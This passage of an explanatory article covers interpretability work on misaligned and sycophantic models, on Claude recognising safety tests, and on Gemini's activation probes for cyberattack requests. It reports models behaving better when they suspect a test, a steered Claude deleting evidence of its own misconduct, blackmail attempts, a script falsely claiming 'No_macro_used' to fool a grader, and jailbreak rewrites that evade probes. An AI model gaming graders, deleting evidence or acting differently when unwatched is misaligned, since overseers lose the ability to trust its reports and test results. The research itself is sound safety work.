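The first case study used a model that had become broadly misaligned after OpenAI fine-tuned it to give inaccurate health information. The researchers collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers and kept the 100 features whose attribution differed most between the two. Many of these features pointed towards words such as "outrage", "fraudulent" and "satan".

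In the second case study, which used 148 pairs, the model sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. In both studies, the researchers steered the faulty model away from each feature and steered a separate, well-behaved model towards it. GPT-5 graded the answers in the first study.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing repeated the steering with the 100 features whose average activation differed most between the faulty and well-behaved models. In both studies, fewer of these features could steer a model towards or away from the fault than those chosen by attribution, and their average effect was smaller. The researchers expect attribution's advantage to grow after broader training, which changes many features unrelated to the fault.

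The same feature came first in both attribution rankings and induced each fault more strongly than any other feature tested. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53 percent and undesirable validation by 40 percent. The first figure must be in percentage points, because the model in the misalignment test started with no misaligned behaviour, and the second presumably is too.

The researchers call this the "provocative" feature. It is most active on long, emotionally charged political arguments, and the words closest to its direction include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". Models steered with it write aggressive, inflammatory text.

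One possible reason that a feature for outrage makes a model more agreeable is that agreement can be inflammatory. For example, when an angry employee asks about resigning, the chatbot might reply that their boss is a monster and they should walk out today. The withdrawn ChatGPT update had also fuelled users' anger. Another explanation is that steering may just make the language more extreme, so that a mildly supportive answer becomes a gushing one and a grader marks it as undue validation. The steering results are consistent with both explanations, which would lead to different repairs.

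### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't say that the model in their second case study is the update that OpenAI withdrew. OpenAI didn't mention any measurement of the model's activations in either of its two accounts of that episode.

The update reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025, and OpenAI spent the next two days watching how people used it and what they said before starting the repairs described earlier. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two accounts, says the company had relied too much on short-term feedback. The second adds that each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that this happened generally.

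Outsiders had even less information. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted ChatGPT's system prompts from before and after the rollback, and had compared them for wording that might have caused the flattery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told the magazine that the company's specification for its models has a section against sycophancy. However, OpenAI's launch process had no test for it.

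Without that test, interpretability could have given only limited help before the launch. Attribution needs prompts that sometimes produce flattery and a grader that can recognise it. A developer with both already has a test for sycophancy and could have caught the fault without looking inside the model. OpenAI responded by adding such tests to its launch process and by letting problems of personality, honesty or reliability block a release. It also planned a trial phase for users who want to give early feedback.

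After the launch, internal evidence might have helped show how much each change contributed, a question OpenAI left open. The company still had the previous version, so it could have compared the two models. But the update involved new post-training with many adjustments, so a comparison would probably have turned up many differences unrelated to flattery. Retraining the model several times, leaving out one change each time, would be more direct but expensive.

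### Whether a feature that can cause a fault did cause it

Steering a good model with the provocative feature makes it validate users too much. To show that the feature caused the flattery in ChatGPT, researchers would also need evidence that it was more active in the faulty update than in the previous version, and that the update's answers depended on this difference.

Even in the laboratory, steering is a poor guide to how much of a fault a feature explains. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated OpenAI's comparison on four open models with roughly 8 to 27 billion weights (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). They chose 126 features that had changed during bad training and whose labels looked relevant, and 25 of them induced misalignment when steered. Steering one feature in Gemma 3 27B raised the misalignment rate to 62 percent, although bad training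 had never raised it above 35 percent in that model. Steering had evidently pushed the model well beyond the fault the researchers were trying to explain.

How much a feature changed during training did not predict how well it steered the model. A feature's ability to induce misalignment also did not predict its ability to remove it. The features that best induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to repair models that bad training had misaligned. The labels were still informative, because features picked at random from the same rankings almost never induced coherent misalignment.

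OpenAI's misaligned persona feature does better, since adding it causes misalignment and subtracting it reduces misalignment. Subtracting it almost completely removed the misalignment caused by insecure code, but was less effective against the effects of bad legal advice. Adding it also doesn't reproduce every effect of training on bad advice. Wang and colleagues found no factual errors when they steered GPT-4o with the feature, whereas models trained on bad advice got the facts wrong in 61 to 92 percent of cases. OpenAI describes steering with a single direction as a "blunt instrument" compared with fine-tuning, which can change behaviour more subtly.

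The feature can also become more active without producing the fault, as it did in the GPT-4o models trained on 5 percent bad data. This makes it useful as an early warning, but a reading above normal is not enough to explain a misaligned answer. Vetter and colleagues found something similar when they trained models on the web documents that most activated 23 persona features. Of these features, 21 became more active, but training on human-written documents did not make the models coherently misaligned. Training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did produce coherent misalignment, at rates of up to about 10 percent.

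Steering shows what happens when a researcher adds a feature, but a developer also wants to know whether the fault would have appeared without it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested this by preventing selected features from changing during the bad training. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and a sparse autoencoder from the interpretability company Goodfire. They first chose features that could both induce and repair misalignment, then added a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

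$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \in K^+} \max(0,\, z_k - z_k^{\text{base}})^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \max(0,\, z_k^{\text{base}} - z_k)^2\Big]$$

Here $z_k$ is a feature's activation in the model under training, $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $K^+$ contains features that rise with misalignment, and $K^-$ contains those that fall. If a feature in $K^+$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, it adds $0.3^2 = 0.09$ to the penalty, but if it falls to 0.3, it adds nothing.

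With a strong penalty, misalignment was 93 percent lower on average across six subjects, even though the researchers had chosen the features using only financial advice. The models still learned to give the bad advice in their training data almost as well as before. The share of incoherent answers rose by less than 3 percentage points. This is much better evidence than steering that the features cause misalignment, because misalignment mostly doesn't develop when they can't move in the harmful direction. Anthropic has experimented with a related approach that uses directions called persona vectors.

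However, the misalignment returned with longer training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found evidence that the models had come to rely on other features or layers. The blocked features therefore normally contributed to misalignment, but it could also develop without them.

No one appears to have run a comparable test on the ChatGPT update. OpenAI could repeat the update's training with the same rewards while stopping the provocative feature from increasing. If the model no longer flattered its users, the feature would be a likely cause of the original flattery. If it still flattered them, the rewards could produce flattery without an increase in that feature, and OpenAI would have to change the rewards.

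## Finding out when Claude thinks it is being tested

OpenAI responded to the flattery episode by adding tests for flattery. Such tests help only if the model behaves the same way with users as it does in tests, and recent versions of Claude often recognise Anthropic's safety tests. Researchers call it evaluation awareness when a model represents its situation as a test, whether or not it says so. If the model also behaves better in those situations, its test scores will make it look safer than it is with users.

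Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of the situations it takes to be real and in none of those it takes to be tests. If it takes a share $r$ of situations to be tests, its overall rate of misbehaviour is

$$m = (1 - r) \times 5\%$$

Suppose a model shows a behaviour in 5 percent of the conversations it thinks are real and in none of those it thinks are tests. If it recognises 80 percent of a company's tests, the company measures a rate of 1 percent. If it also mistakes 1 percent of real conversations for tests, users encounter the behaviour in 4.95 percent of conversations.

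Those numbers are invented, but an outside experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 found a gap of about the same size. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model cheated in 34 percent of runs in an environment designed to tempt it, but in 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The result is tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work and a single environment.

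The researchers in that experiment told the model it was being tested. Developers also need to know when a model works this out for itself, but it may not say so in its written reasoning. Anthropic withheld the full results of one group of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5, which gave the model a chance to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. The model had often said that it recognised these scenarios, and the company expected that it also recognised them when it didn't say so. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, couldn't rule out that the model's low rate of deception was partly due to its awareness of the tests.

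### Weakening test awareness in Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an attempt to measure how much of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising tests. The researchers first used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to compare an early post-training snapshot with the finished model, much as OpenAI did with its misaligned models. On honeypots, which are scenarios written to tempt a model into misconduct, the feature that grew most was for fake or suspicious content. Features on ordinary documents hardly changed. The researchers measured honeypot features only on the prompts, so the growth can't have come from the model saying in its answer that the scenario looked like a test.

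They then chose 14 directions that might represent test awareness and steered the model away from them at every token. Ten were SAE features, including the one for fake content. The other four came from pairs of prompts. For one of these, the researchers took the model's activation after a sentence saying the assistant was being tested and subtracted its activation after a sentence saying the assistant was talking with a user.

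| Test | Model said it was a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypot prompts | Over 80% | 0 | Up to 8–9% |
| 50 research sabotage prompts | 100% | 0 | A few percent at most |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

On the honeypots, weakening any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests much less often, but it led to misbehaviour for only some directions, usually in 1 to 5 percent of cases. As a control, the researchers steered against ten random SAE features at the same strength. This also reduced mentions of testing, though by less, and produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the activations does not by itself explain the misbehaviour. The control is less informative about the four directions from prompt pairs, because the researchers didn't match the steering strength for those directions to the control's.

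The rate of 8 to 9 percent is the highest of 14 results, and the researchers had tuned the steering to produce as large an effect as possible without garbling the output. The rate therefore isn't an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves with users. It was still lower than the rate for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved on about 11 percent of the same prompts without any steering.

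In one honeypot, the model learns that a compliance scan will soon uncover its own misconduct, and that it could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Normally it refused and didn't mention a test. When the researchers steered against the direction representing tests, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that unstated awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal. But the steered model also didn't discuss whether deletion was right. Without steering, Claude usually does discuss this when it misbehaves in these scenarios, so the steering may simply have impaired its reasoning.

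The researchers also looked for signs that the features matter without steering. They took 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier snapshot, which still misbehaved occasionally. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of four features was slightly better than chance at predicting which ones were misaligned. Awareness, at least as these features measure it, therefore explains only a small part of the variation between runs.

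The earlier snapshot was also easier to push into misbehaviour than the finished model, and with some directions it did worse than Sonnet 4. This suggests that training had probably improved the model's behaviour in ways that don't depend on recognising tests. Anthropic adds that awareness and good behaviour could be linked even if the model isn't scheming, because recognising a test might just remind it of its ethical principles.

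### Repeating the experiment on Opus 4.6

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a better control. The researchers derived the random directions from pairs of prompts, just as they did the other directions. One control pair contrasted a train arriving at a station with a train leaving it. They steered at every layer with a strength of one tenth of a typical activation's length, roughly the highest strength they could use before the model's output became strange.

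Only the direction that distinguishes testing from conversation had a clear effect; the other directions and the random controls had much smaller effects. In automated audits, where another model plays the user and tries to draw out bad behaviour, steering Opus 4.6 against this direction made it moderately more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful system prompts. The steered model showed misaligned behaviour more often than unsteered Opus 4.5 but less often than Sonnet 4.5.

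Misbehaviour stayed near zero in every condition on three tests, which covered blackmail, framing someone for crimes and sabotaging research. Rates of flattery and of helping to deceive a user also stayed near zero. Scores on two sets of biology tasks didn't change, so the researchers found no sign that the model was hiding its ability when it recognised a test.

These results are reassuring, but the steering didn't fully remove the model's awareness of being tested. The researchers checked 50 tokens from each blackmail transcript with an activation oracle, a tool that describes activations in text. Steering nearly eliminated statements about being tested, but the oracle's descriptions still mentioned a test in a fairly high share of transcripts. The steered model may therefore have behaved well partly because it still recognised the scenario as a test.

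The increase in misuse is also hard to interpret. It might mean that Opus 4.6 is more likely to help real users with harmful requests than its test scores suggest. Alternatively, checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects that something is wrong with the request. If so, the model would do the same with real users, and the steering removed a useful safeguard. METR, an independent evaluator, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low, but recommended a deeper investigation of evaluation awareness (METR, 2026).

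### Measuring awareness that the model doesn't state

Steering estimates how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour, but a developer also needs to know which tests the model recognises as tests. In one test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer called Kyle planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model chose not to blackmail him and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning. However, the natural language autoencoder (NLA) produced a description of the model's activations that included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

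To turn such readings into a measurement, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript, excluding tool calls, and ran the NLA on each. A grader model then checked the descriptions, and the researchers counted a transcript as showing awareness of being tested if the grader flagged at least one. The hard part was separating descriptions that refer to a test from those that only identify a familiar format. A description that mentions a question in the style of GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, counts, but one that mentions the format of an Indian chemistry exam doesn't. Two of the researchers labelled 186 descriptions by hand, and the grader matched their labels 97 percent of the time.

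By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed awareness in 16 percent of transcripts from a test of whether it takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, although it never said so. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software problems, the figure was 26 percent. Anthropic reports that it was under 1 percent in real claude.ai conversations from users who had allowed the company to train on their data.

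Nobody can observe directly whether the model represents its situation as a test, so the researchers made three changes that ought to raise or lower the measure:

- **Tests against real use.** They compared 16 evaluations with ordinary traffic. Two of 50 internal coding sessions were flagged, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations. Taking about 5 percent as the level of noise, ten of the 16 evaluations exceeded it. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test.
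- **Steering.** They steered the model towards or away from test awareness on six evaluations. The measure rose in the first case and fell in the second on all six.
- **More realistic prompts.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations. One exam question about identifying a compound became a message from a chemist who had just made it in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

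The first and third checks would probably succeed even if Opus 4.6 had not recognised the test and the NLA were guessing from the gist of the conversation. The steering check partly answers this objection because it leaves the original prompts unchanged. But it adds a direction representing being tested to the activations that the NLA then reads, so it shows that the NLA can detect that direction, not that the unsteered model uses it.

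Rewriting prompts is the most practical of the three for a developer. If a test scores high for awareness, the developer can make it more realistic without changing the model, then measure awareness again before trusting the test's results.

### Why the percentages are only relative

A figure of 26 percent doesn't mean that the model thinks there is a 26 percent chance of a test, or that it recognises exactly 26 percent of the problems. The result depends heavily on the number of tokens sampled. If every token had the same independent chance $p$ of producing a flagged description, the share of flagged transcripts with $n$ tokens would be

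$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If sampling 50 tokens flags 26 percent of transcripts, $p$ is about 0.6 percent. Sampling 10 tokens would then flag about 6 percent, and sampling 200 would flag about 70 percent. Real tokens are neither independent nor all alike, but the share flagged clearly depends on how many tokens are sampled.

The measure can also be too low. In the blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the model openly identified as a test. One reason is that the responses run to thousands of tokens and the model's remark takes up only a few, so a random sample can easily miss it. But descriptions of tokens right next to the remark also didn't mention a test, so sampling more tokens wouldn't completely solve the problem.

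The tool and the grader may also affect the measured rate. The Opus 4.6 system card applied the same 50-token rule to readings from its activation oracle, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. It reported very high rates of unstated awareness on a blackmail test, often in transcripts where the model never mentioned a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. For the same reason, these rates are unsuitable for the misbehaviour formula above.

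### Unspoken reasoning about a grader

During training, a grader usually evaluates a model's work, and the model can learn to aim for what the grader will accept. Anthropic found an example while auditing Claude Mythos Preview. One training task prohibited macros. The model wrote a script that used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The model didn't mention a grader, but the NLA's descriptions did, and they presented the variable as a way to mislead it.

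Anyone comparing the script with the variable could see that the claim was false. The NLA also gave an explanation of why the model made the claim, though that explanation may have been inferred from the suspicious script. Still, a developer could act on it by having the grader search the script for macros instead of trusting the claim, so that the grader stops rewarding the trick. Otherwise the model might learn to give users the same kind of false assurance.

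The toy experiment described earlier, in which the system prompt rewards even numbers but the user asks for an odd one, tested whether such representations affect behaviour. The NLA's descriptions also mentioned a suspicion that this was an alignment test, and suggested that Opus 4.6 was still considering both odd and even answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the model from "reward" towards "penalty" at only one token, the bracket that closes the reward formula, using an average over five edited descriptions. This made odd answers much more common, and every answer was still a number.

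However, the researchers couldn't reproduce the preference for even numbers through Anthropic's public programming interface, and even tiny numerical differences in how the computation ran affected it. The experiment is therefore evidence that the NLA can find a representation of a reward that affects the model's answer, but it provides little evidence about how often the Claude that customers use reasons about graders.

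### The J-space as a second way to read unspoken content

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a method for interpreting activations called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later, without relying on a second language model.

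A small change to the activation $h_{\ell,s}$, at layer $\ell$ and token $s$, changes the final layer's activation $z_u$ at every token $u$ from $s$ onwards. The Jacobian is the table of these rates of change. The researchers averaged it over many tokens in 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; s \le u}{\text{average}} \; \frac{\partial z_u}{\partial h_{\ell,s}}$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ estimates its usual effect on the final layer. The model's own last step converts this into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the researchers read the highest-scoring words. Averaging over many contexts favours concepts the model could generally talk about over whatever the current sentence requires. The J-space consists of the activations that can be built from a small number of these word directions, and most of what the model computes lies outside it.

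When Sonnet 4.5 read the emails in a blackmail scenario, the list included "fake" and "fictional" before the model wrote anything. The researchers removed the directions for these words and related ones such as "simulation" and "benchmark", then ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The model wrote that it was being tested in 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7 percent, up from none. In most of the other runs, it declined on ethical grounds and didn't mention a test. These results closely match those from the earlier steering of the same model, but here the only reported comparison is with unaltered runs, not with runs in which the researchers removed directions for unrelated words.

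The J-lens also helps with the worry that an NLA is guessing, because it multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix and so can't infer from a few clues that a scenario looks staged. The researchers used it to compute an awareness score, which is the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" minus the average for 100 unrelated words. They compared this score with the NLA's verdicts at the start of Opus 4.6's turns in audit transcripts. When they paired a position the NLA had flagged with one it hadn't, the flagged position had the higher score about 85 percent of the time.

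The score also passed the NLA study's three checks. It moved in the direction of steering on all six evaluations and fell on all 11 sets of rewritten prompts, significantly on eight. Twelve of the 16 evaluations scored higher than real coding sessions, and ten scored higher than real conversations on claude.ai. The score is crude and can register a discussion of novels as awareness of a test, but its agreement with the NLA is good evidence that both tools detect something in the activations.

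The NLA and the J-lens disagreed about other faults in Opus 4.6. When the model answered the message about vodka in Russian, the NLA described the user as Russian well before the word "vodka", but the J-lens showed no specifically Russian words at those early positions. This is only weak evidence against the NLA's account, because the language of a reply may depend on parts of the activation that the J-lens doesn't read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space changed the model's answer when it had to name the language of a passage, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

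The J-lens also complicates the explanation of the rigged tool. In a transcript where Opus 4.6 silently replaced a tool's wrong result with the right one, the J-lens showed "hiding" before the tool returned its result and "secret" immediately after. In the case described earlier, the NLA output mentioned deception only when the model was giving its answer. The researchers attribute "hiding" to the system prompt, which presented tool calls as private. That could also explain "secret", but the timing of these words is less reassuring than the timing in the NLA output.

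The J-lens takes much less compute than an NLA, but it produces lists of single tokens rather than descriptions. It can show "black" but not "blackmail", which the model's vocabulary splits into pieces. In the toy experiment with even numbers, an automated investigator using the J-lens saw words such as "reward" and "contestant" but couldn't establish that the model suspected a test. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the J-space findings on a model with public weights.

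### What the newest system cards report

Anthropic now measures unstated awareness of being tested in its pre-release audits. In June 2026, it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 talked about being tested significantly more than earlier models did, and that the model's internal representations largely distinguished evaluations from real use. The company had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

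For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that readings of the model's internals link its awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. The figure also matters for ordinary users because Fable 5.2, which is open to everyone, is the same underlying model with added safeguards against misuse (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic, 2026).

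As cheema points out, the system card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness of being tested changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. Awareness might make a model more careful, or it might make the model willing to do something harmful because no real person would suffer. A developer would correct a test score in opposite directions in those two cases. Repeating the steering experiments from Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on Mythos 5.2 would give at least a rough answer, provided the researchers also measured how much awareness remained after steering.

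## How Google put activation probes into Gemini

Anthropic reads its models' activations to judge them before release, and Google also reads Gemini's activations while people are using it. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their work informed the deployment of probes for detecting misuse in the public versions of Gemini. They don't say which design is running or how often it flags real users, but this is still one of the clearest cases of an internal measurement being used in a consumer chatbot.

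The probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google had reason to worry about these requests because Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard security challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, according to the company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). That result passed Google's alert threshold, but the model solved none of 13 more realistic challenges, and Google judged that it had not reached the critical level. Cyber misuse is also hard to detect because a criminal and a defender can ask almost the same question, and both can sound like an ordinary programmer.

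A company could have a second language model read every prompt and look for attacks. This can double the cost of running the chatbot if the second model is about as capable as the first. A probe is much cheaper because it reuses numbers the chatbot has already computed.

### From activations to an alarm

The probe in the refusal example earlier gives one reading for one token, but a prompt has many tokens and the company needs one decision. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on about 3,200 labelled prompts, nearly all of them short, in five steps:

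1. **Record.** Gemini 2.5 Flash reads a prompt, and the researchers save its activation $x_j$ at every token $j$, from one layer halfway through the model.
2. **Transform.** A small network turns each activation into a shorter list of numbers, $y_j$. The simplest probes skip this step.
3. **Score.** Multiplying $y_j$ by a learned direction $v$ gives the token's score, $s_j = v \cdot y_j$.
4. **Combine.** A rule turns all the token scores into one score $S$ for the prompt.
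5. **Learn.** The probe converts $S$ into a probability of an attack, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-(S+b)})$, where $b$ is a learned constant. Training reduces $-\log p$ for attacks and $-\log(1-p)$ for harmless prompts.

Training changes only the probe, not Gemini's weights. When a user sends a prompt, only steps 2 to 4 add work. If the result is above a threshold, the system can apply a safeguard instead of letting Gemini continue.

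Running a probe on live traffic also takes some engineering. *Undercurrent* (2026), which describes a tool for this purpose, explains that a production server processes tokens from many users' requests together, and that the rows of activations belonging to each request change at every step. The software has to track them, or it will score one user's prompt using another user's activations.

### Losing ten words in a million

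Most of the difficulty was in the fourth step. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough for several code repositories, and an attacker's request may be only one sentence of that.

Suppose that tokens in a harmful request score +5, that all other tokens score −1, and that the probe raises an alarm when the combined score is above zero. The table compares three rules for combining the scores:

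| Prompt | Average of all tokens | Highest token | Highest average of 10 neighbouring tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens, 20 of them harmful | 1.4 | 5 | 5 |
| 900,000 tokens, 20 of them harmful | −1.0 | 5 | 5 |
| 900,000 harmless tokens, one of which scores +5 by chance | −1.0 | 5 | −0.4 |

Averaging the token scores catches the short attack but misses the same request in a long prompt. Taking the highest score catches both but also raises a false alarm on the harmless prompt. Such false alarms are more likely in long prompts. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores +5 by chance, a 500-token prompt has about a 0.5 percent chance of containing such a token, and a 900,000-token prompt almost certainly contains one.

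An attention probe, which other researchers had already developed, takes a weighted average and learns which tokens deserve the most weight:

$$S = \sum_h \frac{\sum_j e^{q_h \cdot y_j}\,(v_h \cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q_h \cdot y_j}}$$

Each head $h$ has its own direction $q_h$ for setting the weights and its own direction $v_h$ for scoring the tokens. The probe doesn't have to reread the prompt for each new token, because it can keep running totals of the fraction's numerator and denominator and add to them.

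The weighting helps, but not enough for very long prompts. If a single head gives each harmful token 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 20 harmful tokens in the 900,000-token prompt have a total weight of 20,000. The rest have a total weight of almost 900,000, so the weighted average is still about −0.9. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts and missed 88 percent of the long attacks. This contradicts their statement that attention probes raise too many alarms on long prompts.

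They tried two replacements. MultiMax takes the highest-scoring token for each head and adds the results:

$$S = \sum_h \max_j\,(v_h \cdot y_j)$$

Ordinary tokens can't dilute this score, however many there are. The second design takes the attention-weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens, then uses the highest average. To be flagged, an attack has to score highly over several tokens in a row, or on a token that the probe has learned to weight heavily, so a stray high score is less likely to cause a false alarm.

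### Short training prompts and long test prompts

The researchers tested the probes on four kinds of harmless prompt and five kinds of attack. The harmless prompts included ordinary programming requests and "hard negatives", such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach happened. To make long prompts, the researchers placed short requests before, after or between code repositories. Some attacks were conversations that became malicious over several turns. No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, and the researchers deliberately made the test sets different in kind from the training data.

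They chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted error. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and blocking ordinary users is costly. A false alarm on a hard negative counted less than a missed attack. The main results were as follows:

| Classifier | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
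|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.35% |
| Attention in ten-token windows | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
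| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text classifier | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

The averaging probe missed 14 percent of short attacks and nearly all long ones. MultiMax found almost all the long attacks but flagged 8 percent of harmless long prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82 percent of them. The windowed probe avoided both problems without training on any long prompts, and the researchers selected it for their further experiments.

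Training on long prompts worked just as well but cost 22 times as much, because activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the chips' memory. The extra cost applies only to training, and a company might accept it for one probe. But the researchers trained every design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on the validation set, so the cost adds up quickly.

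The new designs helped much less with conversations that gradually turned malicious. Every probe with a low weighted error missed more than a fifth of these attacks. The linear probe with a moving average missed only 5 percent, but it flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations about security. The training set contained just 41 multi-turn attacks. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs varied training data as well as a good architecture. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), which used the same probe design for three monitoring tasks, similarly reports that the amount of data a probe needed depended more on the variety it had to cover than on how hard the concept was.

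The table probably exaggerates how much the new designs improve on linear probes. On a group of public datasets, the team's linear probe did far worse than a linear classifier that other researchers had trained on the same task. Kramár and colleagues suspect that their training settings suited larger probes. An ordinary attention probe did about as well as any of the new designs on those datasets, where the test data resembled the training data. The main reason to use the new designs is therefore that they cope with long prompts.

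In the paper's results, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro had lower weighted errors than any probe, although the paper says at one point that a windowed probe outperformed all the language models. The probes did beat the smaller Flash-Lite, and they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash.

### Letting a program design the probe

The team also searched for better designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best on a test. It started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. Early on it arrived at MultiMax again, with an added step that learns how much each head should count. The final design was more complicated, using both the highest and lowest values that each head reaches and learned gates that strengthen or weaken the scores.

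AlphaEvolve's search closed about half the gap between the original attention probe and perfect performance. The final design had a weighted error of 2.53 percent, statistically indistinguishable from the windowed probe's 2.64 percent. The comparison slightly favours AlphaEvolve, because its feedback included some long prompts, whereas the researchers used long prompts only to test the windowed probe.

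When the team used AlphaEvolve's automated search to write better test attacks, it sometimes made prompts so long that they crashed the server, because the scoring counted a missing response as a success. The researchers changed the scoring to count missing responses as failures. They report that such surprises were common and that building a reliable test took considerable work, so the search saved less labour than you might expect from the number of designs.

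### Sending the doubtful cases to a language model

Even a good probe raises too many false alarms to be the only basis for blocking users. The windowed probe flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary short prompts and caught 91 percent of short attacks. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack. Out of a million prompts, the probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks and flag about 7,000 harmless prompts, so only about one in 80 flagged prompts would be an attack.

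A cascade deals with this by using the probe for easy cases and a language model for hard ones. It has two thresholds:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } S \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask the language model} & \text{if } \tau_1 < S < \tau_2 \\ \text{attack} & \text{if } S \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

If the cascade passes on a share $q$ of prompts, its cost per prompt is

$$C = c_{\text{probe}} + q\,c_{\text{model}}$$

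The first term is tiny, so the cost is roughly $q$ times that of running the language model on everything. Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade of the windowed probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, which implies that about 2 percent of prompts went to Flash. For the most accurate setting, the paper gives this share as 8 percent in one place and about 3 percent in another. Most of the error bars overlap, so the evidence that the cascade lowers cost is much stronger than the evidence that it lowers error.

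A cascade can be more accurate than the better of its two parts because the two make different mistakes. When the probe is very confident, the cascade uses the probe's answer without passing the prompt to Flash, and that answer is sometimes right where Flash's would be wrong. Beyond a certain point, passing more prompts to Flash therefore increased the error.

Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. They disguised harmful requests with known jailbreaks, and also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite them as stories. They counted a rewritten attack only if Gemini's answer to it was harmful, which ruled out rewrites that had become innocent. The windowed probe missed 2 percent of the known jailbreaks and 42 percent of the rewritten attacks, while Flash missed 9 percent and 21 percent.

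### High-stakes conversations and Claude's classifiers

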